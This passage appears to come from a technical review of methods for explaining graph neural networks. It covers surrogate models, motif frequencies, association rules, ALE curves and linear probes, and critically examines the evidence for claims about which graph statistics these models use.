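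Chen Cai and Yusu Wang published a well-known classifier of this kind in *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Non-Attributed Graph Classification* (2018). For each node, they record its degree and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of its neighbours' degrees. In the example graph, these values are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 0 for node c, and 2, 2, 3, 2.5 and 0.5 for node a. They describe each graph with histograms of these five numbers over all its nodes, and train a standard classifier to predict the graph's label from the histograms. On benchmarks without node features, it was about as accurate as the best GNNs of the time.

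So degrees are enough to do well on those benchmarks, but a particular GNN may not rely on them. Agreement between the two classifiers would not show that it does, because any two accurate classifiers agree on most graphs. If each is right 95% of the time in a two-class task, they must agree on at least 90% of the graphs, even if they use different features. The graphs that the GNN gets wrong are more informative, because a classifier fitted to the labels is not trained to repeat the GNN's mistakes.

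### Agreement beyond chance

Uneven classes also inflate agreement. Take an invented case in which a model assigns 800 of 1,000 graphs to class A and 200 to class B. A rule based on degree gives the same totals and agrees with the model on 900 graphs:

| | Rule: A | Rule: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: A | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Model: B | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

An agreement of 90% sounds high, but a "rule" that ignores the graph and always answers A already agrees on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated classifiers with the same class totals would reach by chance:

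$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_e=0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, so $\kappa=0.22/0.32\approx0.69$. For the constant answer, $p_e$ is 0.8 and kappa is 0. The table also shows that the rule finds only 150 of the 200 graphs that the model assigns to B, and B may be the class that matters, such as toxic molecules.

A surrogate built on graph statistics cannot distinguish graphs whose statistics match, which limits how closely it can match the network's outputs. Some surrogates lose less information because they take the graph itself as input. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) trains a simplified, linear graph model to imitate a GNN, explains that simpler model, and proves bounds that relate the explanation's faithfulness to the imitation error.

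### Motif frequencies as the statistics

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GNNAnatomy*, use motif frequencies. There are two connected patterns of three nodes, six of four nodes and 21 of five nodes, which makes 29 in all. The frequency of a motif is its share among the connected subgraphs of its size:

$$f_i=\frac{\text{number of subgraphs of type }i}{\text{number of connected subgraphs of the same size}}.$$

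Getting these numbers takes a lot of computation. One graph of 94 nodes and 222 links yielded 172,127 connected five-node subgraphs, and the software has to identify the type of each.

Lu and colleagues study a graph convolutional network with four rounds of message passing. The most distant nodes in any of the motifs, the two ends of a five-node chain, are also four edges apart. They remove all atom types and other attributes. In their 2024 experiments, each node starts with its degree. In the June 2025 version, every node starts with the same constant, and max-pooling forms the vector for the whole graph.

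The surrogate changed as well. In 2025 it is a single linear layer, trained on the GCN's probabilities, that multiplies each of the 29 frequencies by a weight. The motifs whose contributions contrast most between the classes serve as the explanation. The earlier surrogate was a small neural network that squeezed the 29 frequencies into ten numbers and predicted the GCN's output from those. Nobody can read such a surrogate directly, so the 2024 work ranked motifs by the rank correlation between their frequency and the GCN's probability, and used the surrogate to estimate what would happen if a motif disappeared. It gave these results:

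| Dataset | Graphs used | GCN accuracy | Similarity of surrogate and GCN | Top motif | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 1,000 | 100% | 0.968 | Triangle | 0.79 |
| Reddit-Binary | 554 | 95.5% | 0.932 | Branching five-node pattern | −0.74 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 81.9% | 0.994 | Six-node ring | 0.68 |

The similarity column overstates how well the surrogate matches the GCN. It reports the cosine similarity between the two models' class probabilities, which can be high even when the models predict different classes. If the GCN gives the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the surrogate gives 0.4 and 0.6, they predict opposite classes, but the cosine is still 0.92. The share of graphs on which both models predict the same class, reported with its kappa, would have been easier to interpret.

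Reddit-Binary, which was also used to test GNNExplainer, contains 2,000 discussion threads. Because counting motifs takes a lot of computation, Lu and colleagues kept only the 554 threads with fewer than 100 users: 453 ordinary discussions and 101 question-and-answer threads. The correlation of −0.74 comes from an even smaller selection. A user of the software picked threads from a map because the two classes lay far apart on it, and these were then narrowed to the ones the GCN classified with high confidence. Selecting threads this way makes a strong correlation more likely. In another group, where the classes had similar shapes, a different five-node motif had the strongest correlation, 0.67. Lu and colleagues infer that the GCN uses different patterns for different groups of threads. They may be right, but strong correlations would also appear in these two hand-picked groups if the GCN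 used a single statistic that correlates with a different motif in each.

MUTAG contains molecules, some of which cause mutations in a bacterium. Lu and colleagues added a six-node ring to the 29 motifs because chemists already considered rings important, and the ring ranked first. The mutagenic molecules have more rings but a lower ring frequency, which is the share of connected six-node subgraphs that are rings. A single six-atom ring has one such subgraph, the ring itself, so its frequency is 1. Two rings that share a bond have 35, of which two are rings, so the frequency drops to 0.06. Reading a low ring frequency as a sign of few rings would therefore reverse the finding. Lu and colleagues discovered this by building artificial molecules with one to seven rings, and they concluded that the number of fused rings separates the classes.

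They also match the second and third motifs on the list to the chemical group NO₂. This match is only plausible, because the GCN in this experiment has no information about which atoms are nitrogen or oxygen and can at most respond to the branching shape that NO₂ shares with other groups.

### Does the model detect triangles?

BA-2Motif is an artificial dataset in which the pattern that separates the two classes is known. Each graph has a random base of 20 nodes and an attached pattern of five. In half the graphs the pattern is a "house", a square with a triangle on top, and in the other half it is a ring. The GCN classifies all of them correctly. Triangles occur only in the house graphs, and triangle frequency has the highest correlation with the GCN's output, so Lu and colleagues conclude that the GCN has learned to use the triangle. They reason that a triangle lies within one link of the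 node that joins the house to the base, while the square reaches two links away, and that the GCN learns no more than the classification requires.

Because of the 1-WL limit, the network cannot in general detect triangles when all nodes start with the same constant feature, however close the triangle is. Starting with node degrees does not help, because the first round of the 1-WL test already computes them.

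The two classes also differ in two simpler ways, the number of links and the node degrees. A house has six links, and its nodes have degrees 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 before it joins the base. The ring has five links, and all its nodes have degree 2. The bases in the standard dataset are trees, so a house graph has 26 links and a ring graph has 25. A surrogate that only counts links would therefore match this GCN on every graph, and so would one that checks for a triangle. Fitting surrogates to this dataset gives no reason to prefer either one.

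A constructed graph can show whether the version with max-pooling detects the triangle itself. The graph consists of two copies of a house graph in which p and q are two corners of the triangle. The link between p and q is removed in both copies, and p in each copy is linked to q in the other. The new graph has 50 nodes and no triangle. Every node has as many neighbours as before, those neighbours have the same degrees, and the same holds at every distance. Each node therefore has the same vector as in the original, and the maximum over all nodes is unchanged. Whatever its weights, the GCN gives this triangle-free graph the same probability of being a house as the original. It must be responding to the pattern of degrees around some node, which accompanies a triangle in this dataset.

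In 2024, Lu and colleagues tested the explanation by removal. They set the triangle's frequency to zero in the surrogate's input, adjusted the motifs that overlap with it, and found that the surrogate's confidence in the house class fell by 0.31 on average. To show that the GCN would react similarly, they deleted nodes and links from the MUTAG molecules to remove a ring, and obtained a cosine similarity of 0.945 between the GCN's probabilities and the surrogate's. The later version deletes links from the graphs and runs the GCN on them, which is a more direct test.

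Even the direct test cannot confirm the claim about triangles, because deleting any side of the triangle also reduces the number of links from 26 to 25. Deleting the side that the triangle shares with the square leaves a ring of five nodes, so an accurate GCN should change its answer whatever it relies on. Deleting either of the other two sides leaves a square with a fifth node attached by a single link, a shape that never occurred in training. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) explains that performance may drop after a removal either because an informative subgraph was lost or because the altered graph is unfamiliar to the model.

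### Trees and rules

ProvExplainer, which Kunal Mukherjee and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits decision trees to the outputs of GNNs used in computer security. Researchers train these GNNs on provenance graphs to identify programs and detect malware. A provenance graph records the activity of a computer system, with programs, files and network connections as nodes and events, such as a program reading a file, as links. The trees use structural features drawn from graph theory and from knowledge of how malware behaves. With general structural features, the trees agreed with the GNN on 95% of cases in program identification, and agreement in malware detection reached 99% with features designed for the task.

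Those figures are high, but they depend on the mix of classes. If 95% of the graphs were harmless and the tree had the same class totals as the GNN, 99% agreement would give a kappa of 0.89. The tree also needed features that experts had designed for malware to reach 99%, and standard graph statistics such as degree or centrality might not work as well.

*ARM-Explainer* produces rules instead of a tree, and it explains individual nodes. The clique-finding GNN gives each node a probability of belonging to the largest clique. A fixed procedure then goes through the nodes from highest to lowest probability and keeps each one linked to all those already kept. The rules describe the probabilities. Their conditions use ten structural statistics, which are also the GNN's inputs, so here the model certainly has access to them.

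Within each graph, the method sorts the nodes into five equal groups by each statistic and five by the GNN's probability. An algorithm from market research, originally meant for finding products that people buy together, then searches for conditions that go with the highest or lowest fifth of probabilities. The support of a rule is the share of nodes that meet both the condition and the conclusion, and its confidence is the share of nodes meeting the condition that also meet the conclusion. The method discards rules with support below 0.05 or confidence below 0.1. It generated 60 rules on two collections of test graphs, 196 social networks from Twitter and 34 large, dense graphs from the BHOSLIB and DIMACS benchmarks. The rules that stood out most are these:

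| Graphs | GNN inputs | Condition | GNN's probability | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2 | Lowest fifth by degree | Highest fifth | 0.085 | 0.50 |
| Dense | 2 | Highest fifth by degree | Lowest fifth | 0.085 | 0.50 |
| Dense | 9 | Highest fifth by spread of neighbours' degrees | Highest fifth | 0.085 | 0.49 |
| Dense | 9 | Lowest fifth by spread of neighbours' degrees | Lowest fifth | 0.080 | 0.48 |
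| Twitter | 3 | Highest fifth by degree | Highest fifth | 0.058 | 0.28 |
| Twitter | 3 | Lowest fifth by degree | Lowest fifth | 0.094 | 0.48 |
| Twitter | 10 | Highest fifth by triangle count | Highest fifth | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Twitter | 10 | Lowest fifth by eigenvector centrality | Lowest fifth | 0.101 | 0.52 |

By chance, a node falls in any given fifth 20% of the time. A confidence of 0.50 is therefore 2.5 times the chance rate, a ratio the paper reports as lift, but the rule is still wrong about half the nodes it covers. The Twitter rule for high-degree nodes is weak, since 28% of these nodes are in the GNN's top fifth and they make up only 29% of that fifth. The rules are informative as descriptions of tendencies, but no single rule would work well as a surrogate for predicting the GNN's outputs.

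The first rule is the most surprising. On the dense graphs, the GNN with two inputs gave high probabilities to nodes with few links, although its training objective rewards well-connected nodes. *ARM-Explainer* treats this reversal as a difference between datasets, but it could also mean that the model had learned the task badly. With nine inputs, the preference for low degree is no longer the top rule, and the median size of the largest clique found rose from 29.5 to 36. The biggest gains came on graphs with a wide range of degrees, where favouring low-degree nodes should do the most harm. On three of these graphs, the largest clique found grew from 13 nodes to 26, from 26 to 58, and from 20 to 46. If the two-input model had learned the task badly, the rule revealed a fault that was not visible in the average score.

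### Correlated statistics

On the Twitter graphs, the leading condition for a high probability changed from degree to triangle count when the GNN received ten inputs instead of three. The two rules select nearly the same nodes, because the logarithms of degree and triangle count have a correlation of 0.98 on these graphs, and most nodes in the top fifth by one are also in the top fifth by the other. The change therefore doesn't show that the second model had learned to use triangles.

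Graph statistics are often correlated, and this makes the weights of a linear surrogate unstable. Suppose two rescaled statistics have correlation $r$. If one refits the surrogate on fresh samples of graphs, the variance of each weight is

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

times what it would be without the correlation. At $r=0.98$ this factor is about 25, so a typical weight is off by five times as much. One sample might give degree a weight of 3 and triangle count a weight of −2, and the next might give 0 and 1. Both surrogates predict almost the same outputs, since the weights add up to 1 in each, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions about triangles.

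The extreme case is a pair of statistics that determine each other. Every connected subgraph of three nodes is either a triangle or an open chain, so the two frequencies in the motif method of Lu and colleagues always add up to 1. If $t$ is the triangle frequency, a linear surrogate with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two computes

$$w_1t+w_2(1-t)=w_2+(w_1-w_2)t.$$

Only the difference between the triangle and open chain weights affects the output, so one can shift all the importance from triangles to open chains without changing any prediction. Ranking them by the size of their rank correlation is equally ambiguous, because the two correlations are equal in size and opposite in sign.

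Decision trees are unstable in a different way. At each branching point, the fitting algorithm picks the statistic that best separates the outputs. When degree and triangle count do so almost equally well, adding or removing a few graphs can change which one it picks, and all the splits below may change as a result. The other statistic may not appear in the tree at all, and a reader may wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant. With rules, similar statistics tend to produce duplicates instead. *ARM-Explainer* includes both the logarithm of degree and degree centrality, which is the degree divided by the number of other nodes. Within one graph, both put the nodes in the same order, so every rule about one has an equivalent rule about the other. The filter for overlapping rules compares only ranges of the same statistic, so it would keep both.

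An easy check is to fit the surrogate many times on random samples of the graphs and see which weights or questions recur. If they keep changing, one can group correlated statistics and report a single contribution for each group. In the example with $r=0.98$, the sum of the two weights has a variance only about 1% higher than the weight of a single statistic would have alone. The data determine the joint effect of degree and triangle count very well, but not how much of it belongs to each.

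Dropping one of the two correlated statistics also stabilises the fit and shortens the explanation. If degree is kept, its weight then reflects both degree and every statistic correlated with it, although the explanation mentions only degree. This does no harm as long as new graphs have the same correlations, but they may not. *ARM-Explainer* found quite different correlations among its statistics on the Twitter graphs and on the dense ones. Finding out which of two correlated statistics a model responds to requires graphs where one changes without the other, such as the triangle-free graph made from two houses.

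### Curves for a single variable

One can also show the effect of a variable as a curve. The older method, partial dependence, sets the variable to a given value for every data point and averages the model's outputs. With correlated statistics this produces impossible cases, such as a node with two neighbours and 40 triangles, when two neighbours allow at most one. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these by moving each data point only a short way from its real value. One divides the range of the variable into intervals with boundaries $z_0,z_1,\dots$, and computes

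$$\text{ALE}(z_h)=\sum_{j=1}^{h}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\in\text{interval }j}\big[f(z_j,x_i)-f(z_{j-1},x_i)\big].$$

The inner sum adds up, over the $n_j$ points in interval $j$, the change in output when the variable moves from the interval's lower boundary to its upper one while the other variables $x_i$ keep their values. Adding the intervals' average changes from left to right gives the curve.

Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2025), in *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction*, adapted the method to GNNs that predict links. Because of message passing, changing one node's features also alters the vectors of the nodes around it, so nodes changed at the same time can affect each other's results. The exact method avoids this by changing one node at a time, while the approximate method saves time by changing all the nodes in an interval together.

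The first tests of both methods used artificial graphs in which two nodes $u$ and $v$ are linked with probability $(x_u+x_v+2)/4$, so the correct curve is a straight line with slope 0.25. The approximate method's error grew with the number of nodes changed, while the exact method's did not. On real data, the difference mattered less. The methods were compared on a citation graph of 159,734 AI papers and a graph of mouse-brain blood vessels with about 1.66 million nodes, using two GNN designs for each. A statistical comparison of the curves found a significant difference in one of the four cases, and a second kind of test found none.

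For the citation graph, both designs predicted a higher chance of a paper being cited when more of its authors worked for large technology companies. For the blood vessel graph, the predicted probability of a link rose with a point's height in the brain in one design and fell in the other, although the two were about equally accurate (they ranked a true link above a false one 88% and 89% of the time). The curves show how each model makes its predictions, and because they contradict each other, at most one can be correct about the brain.

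None of the variables that Kaczyńska and colleagues examined is a graph statistic. Company affiliation and vertical position are node features, and one can change them without changing any links. Degree, however, depends on the links. If the model receives degree as an input, one can change that number and leave the links alone, but the curve then misses whatever the model learns about degree by summing over neighbours. Otherwise one has to change the graph, which can change other statistics too. Adding a link between a and d in the example graph raises the degree of a from 2 to 3, but it also raises the degree of d, creates a second triangle, lowers the clustering coefficient of a from 1 to 2/3 and brings a one step closer to e. Any of these could cause the change in the model's output.

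## Reading statistics from the network's internal vectors

A researcher with access to the model's internals can study its intermediate vectors without changing the graphs. If a simple formula recovers a graph's average degree from those vectors, the vectors encode that information.

### Linear probes

To fit a probe to these vectors, the researcher freezes the trained model, so that its weights no longer change, and runs it on many graphs. Each graph $i$ then has a vector $h_i$ at every layer, and ordinary graph software supplies the statistic $z_i$. A linear probe predicts the statistic as a weighted sum of the vector's entries,

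$$\hat z_i=w^\top h_i+b,$$

where a least-squares fit determines $w$ and $b$. The usual score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(z)}.$$

MSE is the probe's mean squared error, the average of $(\hat z_i-z_i)^2$ over the graphs, and $\text{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the statistic over the same graphs. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. The score can be far below 0 on graphs that weren't used to fit the probe. Fitting a separate probe at each layer shows where a statistic becomes easier or harder to read.

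Researchers prefer linear probes because the next layer of the model also starts by taking weighted sums, so it has access to whatever the probe can read. A more flexible probe might compute the statistic itself from other information in the vectors. However, a linear probe can miss information that the vectors encode nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes between information being present and being linearly decodable.

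In the two-round sum on the five-node graph, a probe for degree scores 1 after the first round, which computes the degrees, and 0.87 after the second. After the first round, the model has computed only degree, but a probe for betweenness still scores 0.53 because nodes with more links also tend to have higher betweenness in this graph.

### Counting four-node cycles

Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues tested their probes on Grid-House, an artificial dataset of 2,000 graphs. Each graph has a random base, which is attached to either a three-by-three grid of nodes or a house in the first class, and to both in the second. The grid contains four cycles of four nodes and the house contains one, so the total is 4 or 1 in the first class and 5 in the second.

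They trained a graph convolutional network (GCN), a GIN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They ran each model 20 times and probed the most accurate run. The plain versions of these models were 90%, 100% and 97% accurate on test graphs. The table gives $R^2$ from the pooled vector onwards, with a dash where the probe did not converge.

| Model and layer | Four-node cycles | Triangles | Density | Average path length |
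|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, pooled | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| GCN, last layer | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| GIN, pooled | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| GIN, next layer | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| GIN, last layer | 0.88 | 0.11 | — | 0.02 |
| GAT, pooled | 0.87 | 0.89 | — | 0.49 |
| GAT, last layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The number of four-node cycles has the highest score everywhere except in the pooled layer of the GAT, where the number of triangles scores slightly higher. In the last layers, the scores for triangles drop sharply, while those for four-node cycles mostly stay high. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues conclude that the models solve the task by counting four-node cycles, which they consider the necessary and sufficient strategy.

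These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the number of cycles is closely tied to the class. If the two classes are equally common and the first is split evenly between grids and houses, a probe for four-node cycles would get an $R^2$ of 0.58 from a vector that contained only the correct class. The last layer of an accurate classifier has to contain roughly that information, and the GAT's score there is only slightly higher, at 0.63.

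The difference between the number of links and the number of nodes also reveals a graph's class. The bases contain no cycles, so if a single link attaches each pattern, a graph with a house has one more link than it has nodes, a graph with a grid has three more, and a graph with both has five more. This difference separates the classes perfectly, so classifying the graphs does not require counting four-node cycles. With the same even split, a probe given only this difference would score 0.93 for four-node cycles, as high as the best score in the table.

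A message-passing model with sum pooling can compute the difference exactly by halving each node's degree, subtracting 1, and adding up the results. It cannot in general count four-node cycles when all nodes start with the same features. The GIN in this experiment used mean pooling, which gives the difference divided by the number of nodes. The classes overlap on that ratio, so the GIN must have used other information as well to classify every test graph correctly, but it cannot be identified from the probes.

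A graph with three houses on one base would be a better test. It has three four-node cycles, fewer than any graph in the second class, but it has five more links than nodes, exactly like the second class. A model that counts cycles would classify it differently from a model that compares links with nodes.

Probing only the best of 20 runs makes it unclear how typical the results are. Choosing the run by accuracy also favours vectors that separate the classes well, which makes any statistic that differs between the classes easier to decode. This may be why Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues found a correlation of 0.992 between a model's accuracy and its highest probe score. They also report that the cycle count is easier to decode when large weights are penalised and harder to decode with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The pooled layer of the GCN fits this pattern,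 as its score rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with the penalty and fell to 0.72 with dropout. In the GIN, however, the penalty lowered the score slightly and dropout left it unchanged.

### Toxic drugs

The same method gave less clear results on ClinTox, a collection of 1,491 drugs labeled for toxicity. The best model, a GIN, had 93% accuracy, but labeling every drug non-toxic would already be more than 90% accurate.

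| Statistic | After round 1 | After round 3 | Pooled | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average degree | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.75 | — |
| Spectral radius | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Density | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Average betweenness | — | — | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Diameter | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
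| Number of nodes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

The steep drops at the pooled layer are partly caused by the method. Before pooling, the model has one vector per atom, but a linear probe needs an input of fixed size. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues therefore sorted the atoms' vectors by length, joined them end to end and filled the remaining space with zeros. Where the zeros begin depends on the number of atoms, so the probe's score of 1.00 for the number of nodes is unsurprising. The probe can also easily overfit because it has so many weights. A molecule of 50 atoms with vectors of 64 entries already needs 3,200 numbers, more than there are drugs in the dataset.

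In the pooled layer, average degree and spectral radius score highest. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues relate the average degree to valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, and argue that atoms with high valency tend to be less stable and less compatible with living tissue. But degree and valency are different things. A double bond is a single link in the graph, and drug datasets usually leave out hydrogen atoms. In a connected molecule with $n$ atoms and $r$ independent rings, the average degree is

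$$\frac{2m}{n}=2+\frac{2(r-1)}{n},$$

so it depends on the number of rings and the size of the molecule, whatever elements the atoms are.

The result for the last layer is also evidence against the claim that these statistics help predict toxicity. If toxicity scores rose or fell steadily with the spectral radius, a probe on the last layer should partly recover the spectral radius, but its $R^2$ is only 0.07. The model might still use the statistic in a non-linear way, for example by treating very low and very high values alike.

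Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues also probed the vectors of single nodes:

| Statistic of a node | Grid-House, GCN round 1 | Grid-House, GCN round 4 | ClinTox, first GIN layer | ClinTox, last GIN layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| PageRank | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Betweenness | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
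| Closeness | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.06 | 0.17 | — | — |

On Grid-House no single statistic dominates, and Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues write that these results did not fully confirm their hypothesis. On ClinTox, degree can be read almost perfectly from the start. The model may not have had to compute it, because an atom's element limits how many neighbours it can have, and many standard sets of atom features include degree itself. Probing the raw input features would show whether degree was already readable there.

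They interpret the middling scores for betweenness as a sign that the model encodes which atoms hold a molecule together. Degree could produce such scores too, as it did in the five-node example, since an atom at the end of a chain has one link and a betweenness of zero. One way to check is to subtract from the vectors everything that degree can linearly predict, then probe what is left for betweenness. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) applies this idea to models of molecules, with chemical composition in place of degree. The check needs a linear probe. In that paper, flexible probes built from decision trees could reconstruct the removed signal, so they still scored highly after the subtraction, even for targets that depend only on composition.

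### Functional groups, centrality and "sense" features

Probing came to graph models from research on language. In *Probing Graph Representations*, an early study of molecules, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) looked for chemical properties instead of graph statistics. They took models trained to predict an electronic property of molecules and probed them for ten substructures, such as benzene rings. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a molecule with the substructure above one without it. The average AUC was 0.925 for a GCN and up to 0.996 for graph transformers, in which every node can exchange information with every other. The sum of the raw atom features already reached 0.844, partly because they recorded whether an atom was part of a ring.

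In *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) probed for centrality directly, using a probe that receives the vectors of two nodes and predicts which node has the higher eigenvector centrality or betweenness. They compared nine ways of producing node vectors, plus a control model that ignores links. On Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers, the GAT did best, with 75.1% for eigenvector centrality and 76.1% for betweenness, compared with 57.4% and 53.8% for the control. The GAT was also the most accurate at classifying the papers by subject, and Zhao and colleagues take such matches between probing and classification rankings as evidence that their probes work.

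The rankings would also match if better models retained more information about all kinds of links and centrality played no part in classification. The probe is also a two-layer neural network, so it may do some of the computing itself. Some scores are hard to explain. On Flickr, a graph of images, the control scored 23.1% for eigenvector centrality, though guessing should get about half of such comparisons right. Reversing the control's answers would make about 77% of them correct.

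Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024), in *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, tried to explain the separate entries of a node's vector, which they call dimensions. They use seven "sense" features that people can understand: degree, clustering coefficient, Katz centrality, eccentricity, the averages of degree and clustering among the neighbours, and the spread of a personalised version of PageRank. For a node with vector $y$ and features $f$, they compute the matrix

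$$E=\frac{y f^\top}{\|y\|\,\|f\|},$$

and read the entry $E_{ij}$ as the extent to which feature $j$ defines dimension $i$.

The formula does not support that reading, because every row of $E$ is a multiple of the same list $f$. Whichever feature is largest for the node will stand out in every row, even if $y$ consists of random numbers. One example is a student in Zachary's karate club whose only friend is the instructor, one of the club's most connected members. The average degree of the student's neighbours is therefore high, so it stands out in the matrix regardless of $y$. To find out whether a dimension tracks degree, one has to compare the two across many nodes, as a probe does.

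Shafi and colleagues also change how the vectors are trained. They add penalties that favour matrices with few large entries and dimensions with little overlap. On six real graphs, this made the matrices cleaner, and accuracy at predicting links stayed within 2% of the original on average. Cleaner matrices are easier to read, but the penalties don't fix the problem with the formula.

### Present but unused

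Even a perfect probe score does not show that the model uses the statistic. Suppose a model stores the results of both rounds of the two-round sum, so that node c has the vector (3, 6), but the model's output layer uses only the second entry. A probe recovers the degree perfectly from the first entry, yet changing that entry would not affect the output.

Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues assume that a property is useful for the task if a probe can predict it from the vectors. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn against this inference, citing work showing that language models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

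A useful comparison is to run the same architecture with random weights on the same graphs and fit the same probes. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, did this with SynFlowNet, a graph transformer that designs drug-like molecules by choosing one chemical reaction after another. Linear probes on its vectors for 32,054 molecules recovered molecular size with an $R^2$ of 0.996 and a standard measure of drug-likeness with an $R^2$ of 0.586, compared with 0.581 for drug-likeness in an untrained copy. Across all eleven properties, the trained model's $R^2$ was never more than 0.036 higher than the untrained model's. Training clearly taught the model something these probes could not detect, since only the trained version can generate good molecules.

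Akhondzadeh and colleagues had found much the same for substructures. An untrained GCN scored 0.905, against 0.925 after training, and an untrained GIN scored higher than the trained one, 0.897 to 0.799. Training often helped much more for properties of a molecule's three-dimensional shape, raising the average $R^2$ of one graph transformer from 0.186 to 0.610.

Untrained models do well because message passing summarises a graph whatever its weights are. In the two-round sum, one round without learned weights produces the degree. *Topology-induced Operators Reveal Complementary Graph Representations without Training* (2026) gives the nodes random features, and a single pass through the graph, with no training, yields vectors that contain information about a node's position and structural role. A high score from an untrained model therefore means that the statistic comes from the architecture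 and the input. The later layers of a trained model may still use it, even though training was not needed to produce it.

Researchers can test the probe itself by randomly shuffling the statistic's values among the graphs and fitting the probe again. Success on new graphs would then point to a mistake in the set-up, such as copies of the same graph in the training and test sets. A S and colleagues found AUCs of 0.49 to 0.52 for shuffled targets, which is chance level.

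Neither comparison detects a probe that reads a correlated statistic, but testing it on well-chosen graphs can. Jahin, Knoblock and Pujara (2026), in *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, probed models of optimisation problems for the number of separate pieces in a graph. The $R^2$ was 0.23 on 300 random graphs. They then used graphs that the 1-WL test cannot tell apart, such as one long cycle and several four-node cycles. The number of pieces varied far more among these graphs, which should have helped the probe, but the $R^2$ fell to −0.01. Probes for the number of four-node cycles failed similarly. The models could never count either one, and the probes had been relying on statistics that correlated with them in random graphs. When they gave each node the probability that a random walk returns to it, the $R^2$ for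 the number of pieces rose to 0.51.

### Removing a statistic from the vectors

To test whether a model uses a statistic, one can erase it from the vectors and run the rest of the model on what remains. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models. It fits a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe can recover the statistic. If the predictions then stay the same, the model did not need the linearly readable information.

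Repeated deletion can remove too much. In the model that stores both rounds, nodes a to e have the vectors (2, 5), (2, 5), (3, 6), (2, 4) and (1, 2). The first probe for degree uses only the first entry, so the method deletes it. The second entry still predicts degree with an $R^2$ of 0.87, so the method deletes that too, leaving nothing. Any later layer would then fail, even one that doesn't use degree.

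Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show that two newer methods remove information more precisely. LEACE, which also works for numerical statistics, makes the smallest change that leaves no linear trace of the target. For a single statistic it computes

$$h'=h-\frac{w^\top(h-\bar h)}{w^\top c}\,c,$$

where $w$ contains the probe's weights, $\bar h$ is the average vector, and $c$ lists the covariance of each entry with the statistic. In the example, the first entry becomes 2 for every node, and the second becomes 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4. Neither entry now has any correlation with degree, but the second still sets a and b apart from d, which has the same degree and different neighbours.

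To show that the loss of this particular information matters, one also has to remove a random direction of the same size and compare the effects. None of the studies that looked for structure in graph models carried out the whole test:

| Study | Untrained model | Shuffled statistic | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Yes | No | Left for future work |
| Zhao and colleagues | No, but a control without links | No | No |
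| Shafi and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Jahin and colleagues | No separate probe scores | No | No |
| A S and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only the effect on probes |

A S and colleagues came closest by training a second network to rewrite SynFlowNet's vectors as combinations of 1,024 features, then switching off single features and measuring how the probes' accuracy changed. In the clearest cases, the probe for the targeted property lost 8 to 23 times as much accuracy as the others did on average. They could not check whether switching off features would change the molecules SynFlowNet designed, because the trained weights no longer existed.

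*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports a fuller test on a language model that predicts the next step of a walk on a graph from the earlier steps in its input. The paper computes the direction in the model's vectors that separates grids from rings. Adding this direction while the model was reading a walk on a ring moved its predictions about 45% of the way towards those for a grid, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions of the same length and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

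Correlated statistics would complicate such a test in a GNN. On the Twitter graphs, for example, the logarithms of degree and triangle count have a correlation of 0.98. If both are linearly readable from a model's vectors, erasing one also erases about 96% of the variance in what a probe can read of the other, so a change in the predictions could come from losing either. On Grid-House, erasing the number of four-node cycles would also remove much of the information about the class, so accuracy would probably fall whether or not the model counts cycles.

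## Neurons and rules stated as conditions on degree

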